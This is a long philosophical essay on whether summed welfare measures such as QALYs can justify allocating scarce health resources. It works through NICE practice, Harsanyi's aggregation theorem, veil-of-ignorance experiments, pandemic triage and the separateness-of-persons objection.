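# Whether Aggregate Welfare Metrics Can Justify Allocating Resources over the Intrinsic Value of Persons

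## What is added up, and what a person's worth is said to be

A welfare metric is a number that represents how well someone's life goes, or how much a benefit would improve it. Governments, health services and charities use such numbers to compare different kinds of benefit, such as a hip replacement and a course of vaccine. Many of them then add up different people's gains and losses and favour the option with the largest total, a step called aggregation. Its defenders see it as the way to take everyone's interests into account at once. Its critics hold that a person has a worth apart from her welfare and her use to others, and that a sum over many people leaves this worth out. The two sides disagree about what an allocator may do when it cannot help everyone, whether the choice is made by a committee, a points formula or a computer program.

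### Scarcity and opportunity cost

Some shortages are physical, as when patients with failing hearts and livers outnumber donated organs, and others are due to a lack of money or staff. Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, a teaching text for medical students, distinguish "micro-allocation", which gives one patient priority over another, from "macro-allocation", which distributes resources across whole populations. The allocator usually knows who will go without in micro-allocation but often doesn't in macro-allocation, which makes the loss easy to overlook.

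Economists call that loss the opportunity cost, the benefit people forgo because the money went elsewhere. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. It explains that a new medicine has to be paid for from existing budgets, so if it costs more than the treatment it replaces, some other service has to lose funding.

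Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, tried to measure the health lost elsewhere when the NHS spends money on new drugs. For new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, they multiplied the health gain per patient by the estimated number of patients and got the equivalent of 3.75 million extra years of full health. The drugs added £75.1 billion to NHS costs. The UK health department uses an estimate that existing NHS services produce a year of full health for about £15,000. On that estimate, spending the same money on existing services would have produced about 5 million years, so the net effect of the drugs was a loss of roughly 1.25 million years of full health.

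That result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. The net effect turned positive when the researchers used £30,000 instead. They also had to infer patient numbers from sales volumes. NICE has said that the effect of its recommendations on other services varies with many factors. But the principle does not depend on the exact price. One of the drugs, trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer, cost £43,206 for each year of full health gained. Naci and colleagues point out that if £15,000 buys a year of full health elsewhere, each year these patients gained meant 2.88 years forgone by other people, who cannot be identified.

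### The quality-adjusted life year

The "year of full health" in these figures is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. It is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. States that people regard as worse than death get negative weights. The term dates from the early 1970s, and in 1977 researchers first proposed using it to compare costs with effects (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). It is now the usual unit in rich countries. A 2026 review of 19 of them found that 15 use it in health care decisions, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

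The calculation has two stages:

*QALYs for one person = the sum, over her states of health, of (years in the state × weight of the state)*

*Benefit of a programme = the sum, over all persons, of (QALYs with the programme − QALYs without it)*

POST illustrates the first stage with an imaginary patient, Helen, who is 55 and has a long-term illness. She walks with difficulty, needs help with washing and is in persistent pain. Her answers to a standard questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety translate into a weight of 0.61, using a table based on how the public values different states of health. Without treatment she would live three more years at that weight, or 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. With treatment her weight rises to 0.97 and she lives five years, which makes 4.85 QALYs. The treatment therefore yields 3.02 QALYs, through both better health and a longer life.

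Helen's sum covers only her own life. Turner and colleagues set out the conditions under which such a sum represents a person's own preferences. The weight she puts on a health state must not depend on how long she will spend in it. She must be willing to give up the same proportion of her remaining life for a given improvement, however long that life is. And she must be indifferent between one certain extra year and an even chance of two years or none. Studies consistently find that people don't meet the last condition, so even within one life the QALY only approximates a person's preferences.

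The second stage needs a different kind of premise, because facts about Helen's preferences don't settle how her gain compares with a stranger's. The usual premise is that each QALY counts the same regardless of who receives it and how, summed up in the slogan "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". NICE adopts this as its standard assumption, with exceptions for specific circumstances. Turner and colleagues treat it as a value judgement that people still contest. Someone can accept QALYs as a fair measure of what a treatment does for Helen and still reject adding them up across people.

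Other metrics have the same structure. Some add up life satisfaction instead of health, and others, such as the value of a statistical life, put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The QALY is a convenient example because its arithmetic is explicit.

### Three programmes and one budget

Suppose a fund can pay for only one of three programmes, which cost the same. Programme A saves one person, who will then live 40 years in full health. B saves two people, who will each live 30 years with a lasting disability that has a weight of 0.6. C eases a mild, non-fatal ailment in 10,000 people, raising each person's quality of life by 0.01 for half a year. The people A or B would save will die now if their programme is not funded.

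| Programme | People helped | Gain for each person | Lives saved | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 QALYs | 1 | 40 QALYs |
| B | 2 | 18 QALYs | 2 | 36 QALYs |
| C | 10,000 | 0.005 QALYs | 0 | 50 QALYs |

C ranks first by the plain sum because it has 10,000 beneficiaries, even though each gains the equivalent of less than two days in full health.

Counting lives favors B, which saves two people, while A saves one and C saves nobody. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, note that this rule has the advantage of not comparing lives. The disability weight doesn't affect this count, but it changes the ranking in the QALY sum by reducing B's total from 60 years to 36, below A's 40.

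A third approach compares people one at a time and helps whoever has the strongest claim. A claim is one person's moral demand for help, and its strength depends on what she stands to lose. This favours A, because its beneficiary would lose 40 healthy years and nobody else would lose as much. Someone who thinks that all three dying people stand to lose the same thing, the rest of their lives, would rank A and B equally under this approach. The approach partly resembles the "rule of rescue", the conviction that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death. Following such a rule can be expensive. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts prices of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that each QALY gained probably means losing between 6 and 60 elsewhere in the NHS.

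The fund could also draw lots among the programmes, giving each of the 10,003 people a one-in-three chance of getting help. Persad and colleagues grant that lotteries are quick, hard to corrupt and respectful of people's equal status, but they consider it inappropriate to choose at random between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months. They consider each simple rule inadequate on its own, and recommend a combination that includes the number of lives saved, prognosis, a lottery and some priority for the young. The fund cannot choose a rule on medical facts alone, because doctors can establish how long the person in A would live but not whether her 40 years should outweigh 10,000 small comforts.

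Actual appraisals also adjust the plain sum, and the adjustments can change the order. NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so a year of health 40 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as one now. Discounting reduces A to about 21 QALYs and B to about 22, reversing their order, while C stays close to 50. NICE also gives extra weight to gains for the severely ill, and POST reports that the highest multiplier is 1.7. If A and B qualified for that multiplier and C received no extra weight, the undiscounted totals would be 68, 61 and 50, and A would rank first. With both adjustments, the totals are about 36, 38 and 50, and C ranks first again. The adjustments change what goes into each total, but the option with the largest total is still preferred.

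### Three meanings of "intrinsic value"

In 1962 the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had too few dialysis machines for the patients who could benefit, so a committee had to choose whom to treat. After applying medical criteria, it considered "social worth", the contribution each patient might make to society. Jonsen and Edwards write that in practice this favoured popular people over unpopular ones, school graduates over the uneducated and the devout over the unreligious. Persad and colleagues quote a critic who said that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Nearly everyone now agrees that the committee was wrong to make a person's claim to live depend on her usefulness. People often express this by saying that persons have intrinsic value, but the phrase covers at least three ideas, each of which bears differently on the three programmes.

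**Equal moral standing** means that each person matters, and none matters more than another because of wealth, talent or popularity. The Seattle criteria violate this principle. It is much less clear whether adding up welfare does. Persad and colleagues cite equal moral status as a reason for lotteries, since people with equal status have an equal claim to what is scarce. A defender of the QALY total can argue from the same premise that adding up QALYs is fully consistent with equal status, because a unit of health counts the same in anyone's life. Equal standing alone therefore does not settle the choice between A, B and C.

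**Worth that cannot be traded.** On this view, a person's worth has no equivalent, so nothing could make up for losing her the way one sum of money makes up for another. Kant called this worth dignity and contrasted it with price. If persons have this kind of worth, comparing A with C looks mistaken from the start, because no number of half-years of mild relief could replace a life. The idea gives less guidance in choosing between A and B, since someone will die whatever the fund does.

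**Value that does not depend on welfare.** On this view, a person's life matters over and above how well it goes, so a metric of health or happiness misses part of what is at stake when she might die. This is an objection to what is measured, and in principle a more complete sum could meet it. Suppose the fund adds a fixed amount *v* for every person saved, whatever her health. The totals become 40 + *v* for A, 36 + 2*v* for B and 50 for C. C wins if *v* is below 7, B wins if it is above 7, and A never comes first. So someone can firmly believe that persons have value beyond their welfare and still be an aggregator who includes that value in the sum.

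A critic who says that QALYs ignore the intrinsic value of persons may have any of these ideas in mind, and a reply to one can miss the others. Giving every QALY the same weight answers a worry about favouritism, but not the objection that lives should not be weighed against minor ailments at all. Adding a bonus for each life saved does not answer that objection either, because enough small benefits could still add up to more than a life and its bonus.

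### Helping some people and harming others

Many objections to maximising welfare come from cases in which someone harms one person to benefit others. In the standard example, a surgeon kills a healthy visitor and uses the organs to save five patients. In another case, a doctor has only enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. If the doctor treats the five, five people live and one dies, as in the surgeon's case. Yet most people accept the doctor's choice and are appalled by the surgeon's.

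The visitor has a right that the surgeon not kill him, and this right would explain why killing him is wrong even if totals were a perfectly good guide to distributing drugs. When a fund pays for C instead of A, the person A would have saved dies of her disease, not from an attack by the fund. Her complaint is that the fund could have prevented her death but spent the money on something else. Allocation mainly raises complaints like hers, and an argument against killing the visitor does not automatically support them.

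The line between harming people and failing to help them is not always clear. When a health service closes a clinic to pay for a new drug, the clinic's patients lose something they already had, and they may well feel that the service has harmed them. Taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another is even harder to describe as only a failure to help. In the three programmes, nobody has received anything yet, so the choice is only about whom to help.

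The question is whether a larger total of welfare can by itself justify leaving a person without help and, if it cannot, what more the allocator owes her. "By itself" excludes reasons unrelated to the total, such as an earlier promise to the patients in C. It also excludes scarcity, which explains why the fund must leave somebody without help but not why it should be her. Proposals for what more she might be owed range from a chance in a lottery to a rule that very small benefits can never outweigh a life, however many there are. If the fund pays for C, it can tell the person in A that 50 is more than 40. A defender of aggregation thinks this is a sufficient answer, provided the figures are right and complete.

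## The case for adding up welfare

The early utilitarians held that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but they gave little reason for adding welfare up across people. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each person affected and then "take the balance". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify the summing, and notes that John Stuart Mill did not even state it explicitly. Later defenders argued for it, and their arguments give the person in programme A a fuller answer than the fact that 50 is more than 40.

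### Equal concern

The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for people amounts to adding up their welfare. His reasoning, quoted on the blog Philosophy et cetera, is that concern for someone means seeking her good, so equal concern for everyone means seeking everyone's good equally, which requires giving equal weight to equal interests. Hare thought this led directly to Bentham's formula, that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, and from there to utilitarianism. On his view, adding up welfare is a way of respecting persons, and an allocator who ignored the 10,000 people in programme C because each gains so little would fail to treat them as equals.

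A precise argument leads from giving everyone's welfare equal weight to ranking outcomes by total welfare. If a unit of welfare is worth the same whoever has it, moving a unit from one person to another leaves the outcome equally good. Enough such moves can turn any distribution into any other with the same total, so all distributions with the same total are equally good. If an outcome is also better whenever someone gains and nobody loses, a larger total is always better.

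Critics can reject the assumption that a unit of welfare is worth the same whoever has it. Suppose one person's welfare is 10, another's is 50, and the allocator can give either of them 10 more. The plain sum is the same either way. If the allocator instead adds up the square roots of people's welfare, helping the worse-off person gives the higher total, because her square root rises by 1.31 and the other's by only 0.67. This rule is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. It is just as impartial as the plain sum, since neither depends on who the two people are, so impartiality alone doesn't justify choosing the sum.

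Hare's further premise, which does support adding up welfare, is that equal concern means treating other people's interests as a prudent person treats her own, present and future. A prudent person accepts an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, and nobody thinks the loss during that hour makes the trade unfair. If gains and losses in different people's lives relate to each other in the same way, it is natural to add them up. John Rawls objects that they don't, because different people live those lives. The next section discusses his objection.

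### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up welfare without relying on this comparison with prudence. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) begins by acknowledging that economists had largely given up the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions. The fashionable replacement was a function whose form each economist could choose to suit his own values. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions on choices under risk greatly narrow the forms this function can take.

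His theorem concerns a fixed group of *n* people and a set of lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Someone's preferences obey expected utility theory if there are numbers, called utilities, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. Write *p(x)* for the probability that lottery *p* gives to outcome *x*. The conditions are:

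- Each person *i* ranks lotteries by her expected utility, *Uᵢ(p) = Σ p(x)uᵢ(x)*.
- Society also ranks lotteries by an expected utility, *W(p) = Σ p(x)W(x)*.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society: if *Uᵢ(p) = Uᵢ(q)* for every *i*, then *W(p) = W(q)*.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that never affects the ranking:

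*W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ*

Greaves uses a stronger version of the indifference condition, which adds that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This addition ensures that everyone's utility counts positively.

By the indifference condition, society's expected utility, *W*, can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. An even mixture of two lotteries puts each person's expected utility halfway between its values in the two, and expected utility theory requires the same of *W*. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any other proportion. The only functions that meet this requirement for all mixtures are weighted sums plus a constant, so *W* must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

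The theorem rules out the square-root rule, as a small case shows. Suppose a medicine can go entirely to one of two patients, Ann or Ben, giving that patient a utility of 1 and the other 0, or be shared equally, giving each ½. Tossing a coin for the full dose gives each patient an expected utility of ½, the same as sharing. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and sharing, so society must be too, and the value of sharing must equal the average value of the two unequal outcomes. But the square-root rule gives each unequal outcome a value of 1 and sharing a value of 1.41. The theorem therefore challenges prioritarians in a way that Hare's appeal to equal concern does not.

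Anyone who thinks sharing is better has to give up one of the conditions. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition that links society's ranking to people's prospects. Others reject it because people may judge their prospects on the basis of false beliefs. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory, and that a single utility scale can hide values that have no common measure.

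### What the theorem does not prove

Harsanyi's conditions don't make the weights equal. If QALYs served as the utilities, B would beat A if the fund weighted B's patients more than 11% above A's patient, and A would beat C if it weighted A's patient more than 25% above C's. The theorem allows either choice. Ruling out such favouritism requires the extra condition that swapping people's positions makes no difference.

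Equal weights have no meaning until people's utilities are measured in a common unit. A person's choices don't determine the scale of her utilities, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, her choices and society's ranking stay the same. The theorem therefore neither assumes nor provides a way to compare Ann's gains with Ben's. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons and draws on an old proposal to use the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit. Health services stipulate a common unit, the QALY.

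The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different problem, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. A woman might be indifferent between ten more years for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 30 more years and immediate death. If death has utility 0 and 30 years has utility 1, ten years must have utility ½. On this scale, the first ten years are worth as much to her as the next 20. But perhaps every year is equally good for her and she dislikes gambling with her life. In that case the sum of utilities is not a sum of welfare, and maximising the sum of utilities would favour people with fewer years ahead of them, much as a prioritarian would.

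Greaves replies that there may be no fact for Sen and Weymark to appeal to. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no single precise meaning, so nothing settled whether 30 years were "really" three times as good as ten. Harsanyi made the word precise, and she regards the remaining dispute as one about language. Her reply may succeed in defending Harsanyi, but it does not help a health service that adds up QALYs. On the QALY scale, 30 healthy years are three times as good as ten. That scale matches a person's utilities only if she is neutral about risks to her length of life, and people generally aren't. For the woman in the example, the theorem supports adding up something other than QALYs.

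### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, objected to the condition that society's preferences obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Ben are alike in every relevant way and the medicine can't be divided. Society is then indifferent between saving Ann and saving Ben. Under expected utility theory, it must also be indifferent between giving Ann the medicine and tossing a coin for it, because the toss is worth the average of two equal amounts. Yet the toss seems fairer, since it gives Ben a chance. Diamond thought an individual could reasonably care only about final outcomes, but society should also care about how it reaches them.

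Harsanyi was unwilling to relax the standard for public decisions. The subtitle of one of his 1975 articles asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". His defenders can still recommend coin tosses for practical reasons, because they prevent favouritism and the resentment it causes. But if an incorruptible doctor gave Ann the medicine for no particular reason, and nobody ever found out how the doctor decided, many people would still think that Ben had missed out on something.

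Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ben dies after a fair draw" and "Ben dies because the doctor picked Ann" are different outcomes, so society can prefer the fair draw without violating expected utility theory. Whether the theorem still holds depends on why fairness matters. If unfair treatment makes Ben's life go worse, it holds, but the utilities must now include fairness, which QALYs leave out. If fairness matters without being good for anyone, society may prefer one option to another even when every individual is indifferent between them, which violates the condition that leads to the sum. The reply also risks making the theory empty, because a defender could explain away any violation by adding details to the outcomes.

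Defenders of expected utility also point out that after the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the doctor again faces a choice between giving Ann the medicine and tossing a coin. If a toss was better before, it seems to be better now, so the doctor would never stop tossing. The natural reply is that Ben has already had his chance. This is convincing, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on its history, so it again relies on describing the outcome more fully.

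Diamond's case is a tie, but if a toss is better there than simply choosing Ann, it should still be better when it slightly reduces welfare, for example because the medicine loses a little strength during the delay. Fairness would then justify giving up some welfare. A later section discusses how much, which matters for lotteries between unequal groups.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Harsanyi also argued that a moral judgement is the preference a rational, self-interested person would have if she had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. On standard assumptions about risk, she would choose the option with the highest average utility. In a fixed group, that option also has the highest total utility.

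Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three dying patients would survive with probability 1/3 under programme A and 2/3 under programme B. Her expected gain in QALYs would be 40 ÷ 3, or about 13.3, under A and 36 ÷ 3, or 12, under B. She would therefore choose B if she cares about survival and A if she cares about QALYs. The argument supports maximising the sum of whatever matters to her, but it doesn't show what that is.

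With programme C included, she might be any of 10,003 people. Her expected gain is 0.0050 QALYs under C, 0.0040 under A and 0.0036 under B. Choosing C over B raises her chance of being a patient who dies, from 1 in 10,003 to 3 in 10,003, in return for an almost certain but small improvement in comfort. A person who values QALYs in the standard way accepts that risk.

Rawls made the idea of choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" famous, but reached a different conclusion. His choosers don't know the odds, and he thought they would pick the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, call his veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin", because Harsanyi's choosers know that they have an equal chance of each position. Maximin alone doesn't settle which of the three programmes to fund, because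 somebody dies whichever the fund chooses.

### What people choose behind the veil

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on the thin veil, with more than 6,000 participants. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. One group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want purely out of self-interest. Pushing gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living, and not pushing gave them 1 in 6. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and approved of pushing more often than a control group that skipped the exercise. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a real choice between charities, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a medical dilemma, which The Ladders describes as whether to take one patient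 off oxygen to save nine others.

To check that impartiality caused the effect, the researchers gave 735 people a case in which a self-driving car could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others did the same kind of arithmetic with those odds reversed. Participants given equal odds were more likely to accept that the car should save the nine.

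Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a choice much closer to the fund's. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In the first study, with 414 participants, 66% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, against 53% of the control group. A repeat with 1,256 participants found 61% against 53%. Its results by age show who had changed their minds:

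| Age of participant | Accept saving the younger patient, no exercise | Accept it after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between the age groups. Only 37 people over 60 completed it and passed the comprehension checks, so the figure for that group is imprecise. The shift remained large, however, when Huang and colleagues included those who had failed the checks.

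Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) criticise the method in *Moral Decision Making*, a review of this research. They object that the instructions told participants to answer selfishly, and that giving them exact odds turned a moral question into a gamble. These are fair objections to Rawls's veil, but Harsanyi proposed selfish choice with equal odds. Martin and colleagues also object that in the car case nine of the ten positions favoured the same answer. Bruno and colleagues report that when some of these critics ran their own version, with even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, support for saving more people still rose. In their own experiments, Bruno and colleagues found that the veil affected judgements, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information.

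Other experiments weaken the case for adding up welfare. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes research in which the AI company DeepMind asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, participants who didn't know their position were more likely than others to choose helping the worst-off player over maximising the total, in all five studies. The results may conflict with those from the ventilator case because one patient dies there under either rule, so concern for the worst-off favours neither, whereas in the harvesting game some players are poorer and the assistant can help them.

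Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, claim that their findings support consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. That claim is too strong because the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues are more careful in the ventilator paper, where they accept that experiments cannot settle which policy is right.

### Whether the loser is bound

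Suppose the fund chooses B and tells the person in A that she would have agreed to this if she hadn't known who she was. She can reply that she never agreed to anything. A real agreement binds partly because someone made it, and no one made this one. She was also always the patient whom only A could save, so she never had a 2/3 chance of survival. That figure describes the chances of someone who doesn't know which patient she is, and she was never in that position.

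The ventilator study suggests that ordinary people see the difference. In the larger sample, 77% wanted the younger patient saved when they might have been either patient, but only 61% of that sample then said that saving the younger patient was morally acceptable. At least 16% therefore chose the rule for themselves but didn't call it morally acceptable. People who actually lose out also change their minds. In an experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), people who didn't know their status preferred inequality that favoured the top. Those who then learned they were at the bottom wanted more equality, and their views shifted again when their status changed.

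The argument is stronger when people really don't know how a rule will affect them. People who set a hospital's rules before an epidemic mostly don't know whether they will need a bed, and a rule that saves more of them may improve each person's chance of survival. If it does, even someone who is later denied a bed has benefited from that better chance. But some people know in advance that a rule will disadvantage them, such as those born with a disability that lowers their QALY score. For them, and for the patient already waiting when the fund makes its choice, the imagined agreement is at most evidence that the rule is impartial, not that they have accepted the loss.

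### Hospital beds in the pandemic

In March 2020, intensive care doctors in northern Italy had more patients than beds. A working group of their professional society recommended replacing "first come, first served" with a rule that favoured patients with the best chance of survival and the most expected years of life. A frail patient might need a ventilator for so long that two or three others died waiting. The group also recommended moving patients who were not responding to treatment out of intensive care to make room for others. A Spanish medical society gave similar advice, and national ethics bodies in both countries then objected.

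de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2022), in *Allocating Hospital Beds in the Pandemic*, side with the doctors. Their basic principle comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one person's good matters no more than another's unless more good is likely to come about in one case. They argue that a right to health protection gives little guidance when there isn't enough care for everyone, and that the best way to honour it is to get the most health from the available beds.

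They support this with a computer simulation based on more than 9,000 British intensive care admissions. Refusing patients above an age limit reduced the years of life lost by 8.14%, compared with first come, first served. The reduction rose to 11.7% when admitted patients were also discharged if they no longer met the criteria and others needed their beds. Triage mostly changed who died and had a negligible effect on the number of deaths, so its advantage depends on the premise that years of life in different people can be added up.

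De Lazari-Radek and Singer finally recommend a simpler rule than totalling QALYs, which is that hospitals should minimise the years of life lost and consider quality of life only in extreme cases, such as advanced dementia. They argue that finer judgements of quality would place an intolerable burden on staff, but they do not object in principle to using them as a tie-breaker. Under this rule, programme A counts for 40 years, B for 60 and C for none, so B ranks first.

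They also treat social worth mainly as a practical matter. They would give priority to health workers and other essential staff, who help to save others. They oppose ranking patients by their wider value to society because that value is too hard to assess and people disagree about what counts. Yet they would refuse a convicted serial killer a bed in a full unit. On this view, the Seattle committee's choices look wrong because its members were poor judges of social benefit. A critic who thinks usefulness should never affect a person's claim to live will want a stronger reason to reject those choices.

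## The objection that persons are separate

Rawls objects that, in Hare's comparison with prudence, the person who goes to the dentist is also the one who escapes the toothache, so she benefits overall. When a fund lets one patient die and eases 10,000 minor ailments, no one person bears the loss and receives the gains that are meant to outweigh it. The objection rests on the fact that each person has only her own life, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

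### Rawls, Nozick and Nagel

In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He first explains the view's appeal. Each of us may accept a sacrifice now for a greater advantage later, and it is easy to suppose that a society may likewise balance losses to some of its members against gains to others. Rawls calls this the most natural way of arriving at utilitarianism, though not the only one. To apply one person's reasoning to a whole society, utilitarians imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and arranges them into a single system. Rawls argues that "many persons are fused into one" as a result, so how satisfactions are spread among people matters no more, in itself, than how one person spreads his own over time.

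The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar criticism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that talk of sacrificing someone for the good of society is misleading because society is not a being with a good of its own. There are only different people with their own lives, and using one of them for the others benefits only the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that he combines the claim that gains to others never outweigh a person's loss with the claim that anyone who imposes such a loss wrongs the person who bears it. The second claim protects people from what others do to them but does not entitle them to help, so it gives the patient in programme A no complaint if the fund chooses C.

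Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, adapts Thomas Nagel's example of parents whose children's interests conflict. Suppose first that a family can move to the city, where a child with a painful disability could get treatment, but the same child would lose friends and the pleasures of the countryside. The parents need only ask whether the treatment is worth those losses to the child. Now suppose that a healthy sibling would suffer the losses instead. Steuwer thinks that the parents may move even if the sibling would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain, so the sum of gains and losses no longer determines what they should do. Nagel held that treating two people's interests as if they belonged to one person distorts their competing claims.

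The thought is older than all three. Steuwer traces it to Richard Price. In 1758, before Bentham had published his system, Price attacked the idea that public happiness is the only standard of justice. He asked what difference there could be, on that view, between giving one being more enjoyment than suffering and making many people miserable so that a greater number could be happy.

### From one life to many

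The shared argument has four steps:

1. Within one life, a loss now for a larger gain later makes sense because the person who loses also gains.
2. When one person loses and others gain, the loser gets nothing in return.
3. So what makes the trade acceptable within one life is missing between lives.
4. So the fact that a person may make such trades in her own life does not show that an allocator may make them between lives.

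Suppose a patient can choose between gaining 40 QALYs and gaining 50. If she chooses 50, she is 10 QALYs better off. If the fund chooses C over A, the total is also 10 QALYs higher, but no single person receives the extra 10.

Utilitarians can reject the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may start from the general principle that it is rational to accept a smaller burden to avoid a larger one, whoever bears them. Prudence is then the one-person case of that principle, and utilitarians have not extended a rule for individuals to society. To block this reply, Rawls and Nozick need to show that accepting the smaller burden makes sense only because the same person gains. That is a plausible account of why people go to the dentist, but it is less plausible as a limit on what people have reason to do, since a parent who loses a night's sleep to comfort a sick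 child has a good reason even though the child will never return the favor.

The argument therefore undermines one reason for adding up welfare without showing that adding it up is wrong. Steuwer distinguishes a demand on the arguments for a moral principle from a demand on the principle itself. He notes that Sidgwick was a utilitarian even though he took the distinction between persons to be fundamental to what it is rational for an individual to pursue. A critic who wants to reject adding up welfare, whatever the argument for it, has to say what is wrong with it. Critics have said that it treats society as one person, that it ignores people who lose out and are not compensated, and that it treats people as replaceable containers of welfare.

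### Society as one person

Hardly any utilitarian has claimed that humanity is one large person. Steuwer finds that J. J. C. Smart came close when he asked why, if we accept the dentist's drill to prevent toothache, we shouldn't impose similar pains on some people to spare others. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis recommended imagining that one lives everyone's life in turn, which combines them into one long life. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't depend on either idea, since it starts from separate people with their own utilities.

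Harsanyi's other argument, in which a chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, is more exposed to this objection. Nagel complained that choices behind a veil of ignorance treat actual lives as if they were the possible lives of one person. Steuwer agrees, because a bad possibility that never comes about can be disregarded, whereas somebody has to live an actual bad life. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, is more favourable to Harsanyi. He grants that comparing outcomes by how much goodness they contain does, in a sense, ignore the separateness of persons. But he thinks that choosing an outcome does not ignore separateness in the same way if each person, not knowing who she was, would prefer it from her own point of view.

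A more radical criticism is that the total does not exist because nobody experiences it. The writer C. S. Lewis argued in 1940 that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice as much. He concluded that once one person has suffered as much as a person can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could. Lewis is right about toothache, but his conclusion implies that a second victim of the worst torture would add nothing to the suffering in the world. In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), the utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell argues that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, other things equal, and that only views which accept this fully respect the separateness of persons. Norcross, in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), also calls it untenable to deny that harms to different people can combine to make an outcome worse.

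### Losses without compensation

According to Steuwer, the philosopher David Brink thinks the separateness of persons is at its core a ban on sacrifices without compensation. Brink finds the ban plausible as a principle of individual rationality, since a person who gives something up should get something better in return. But it would be far too strong as a moral principle, because nobody would have a duty to make even a small sacrifice for another person, and a government could not tax the rich to pay for hospitals used mainly by the poor.

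The ban is no more useful to the fund. Three people die if the fund chooses C, while two die and 10,000 remain uncomfortable if it chooses A, and in neither case do those people get anything in return. Because the ban rules out every option, it cannot be used to show what is wrong with one in particular. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (McKerlie, 1988) considers a narrower version, on which gains to some people cannot outweigh someone else's loss or sacrifice. That version might protect patients whose clinic a health service wants to close, but it does little for the three dying patients if the fund's failure to help them does not count as imposing a loss.

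Nagel proposed a way to compare complaints that does not require full compensation. The allocator looks at each option from each person's point of view and chooses the option that is least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object to it. If QALYs measure the complaints, the fund should choose A, as it would if it met the strongest claim. Nagel doubted that his proposal was a complete solution, and under it the number of people with a complaint makes no difference.

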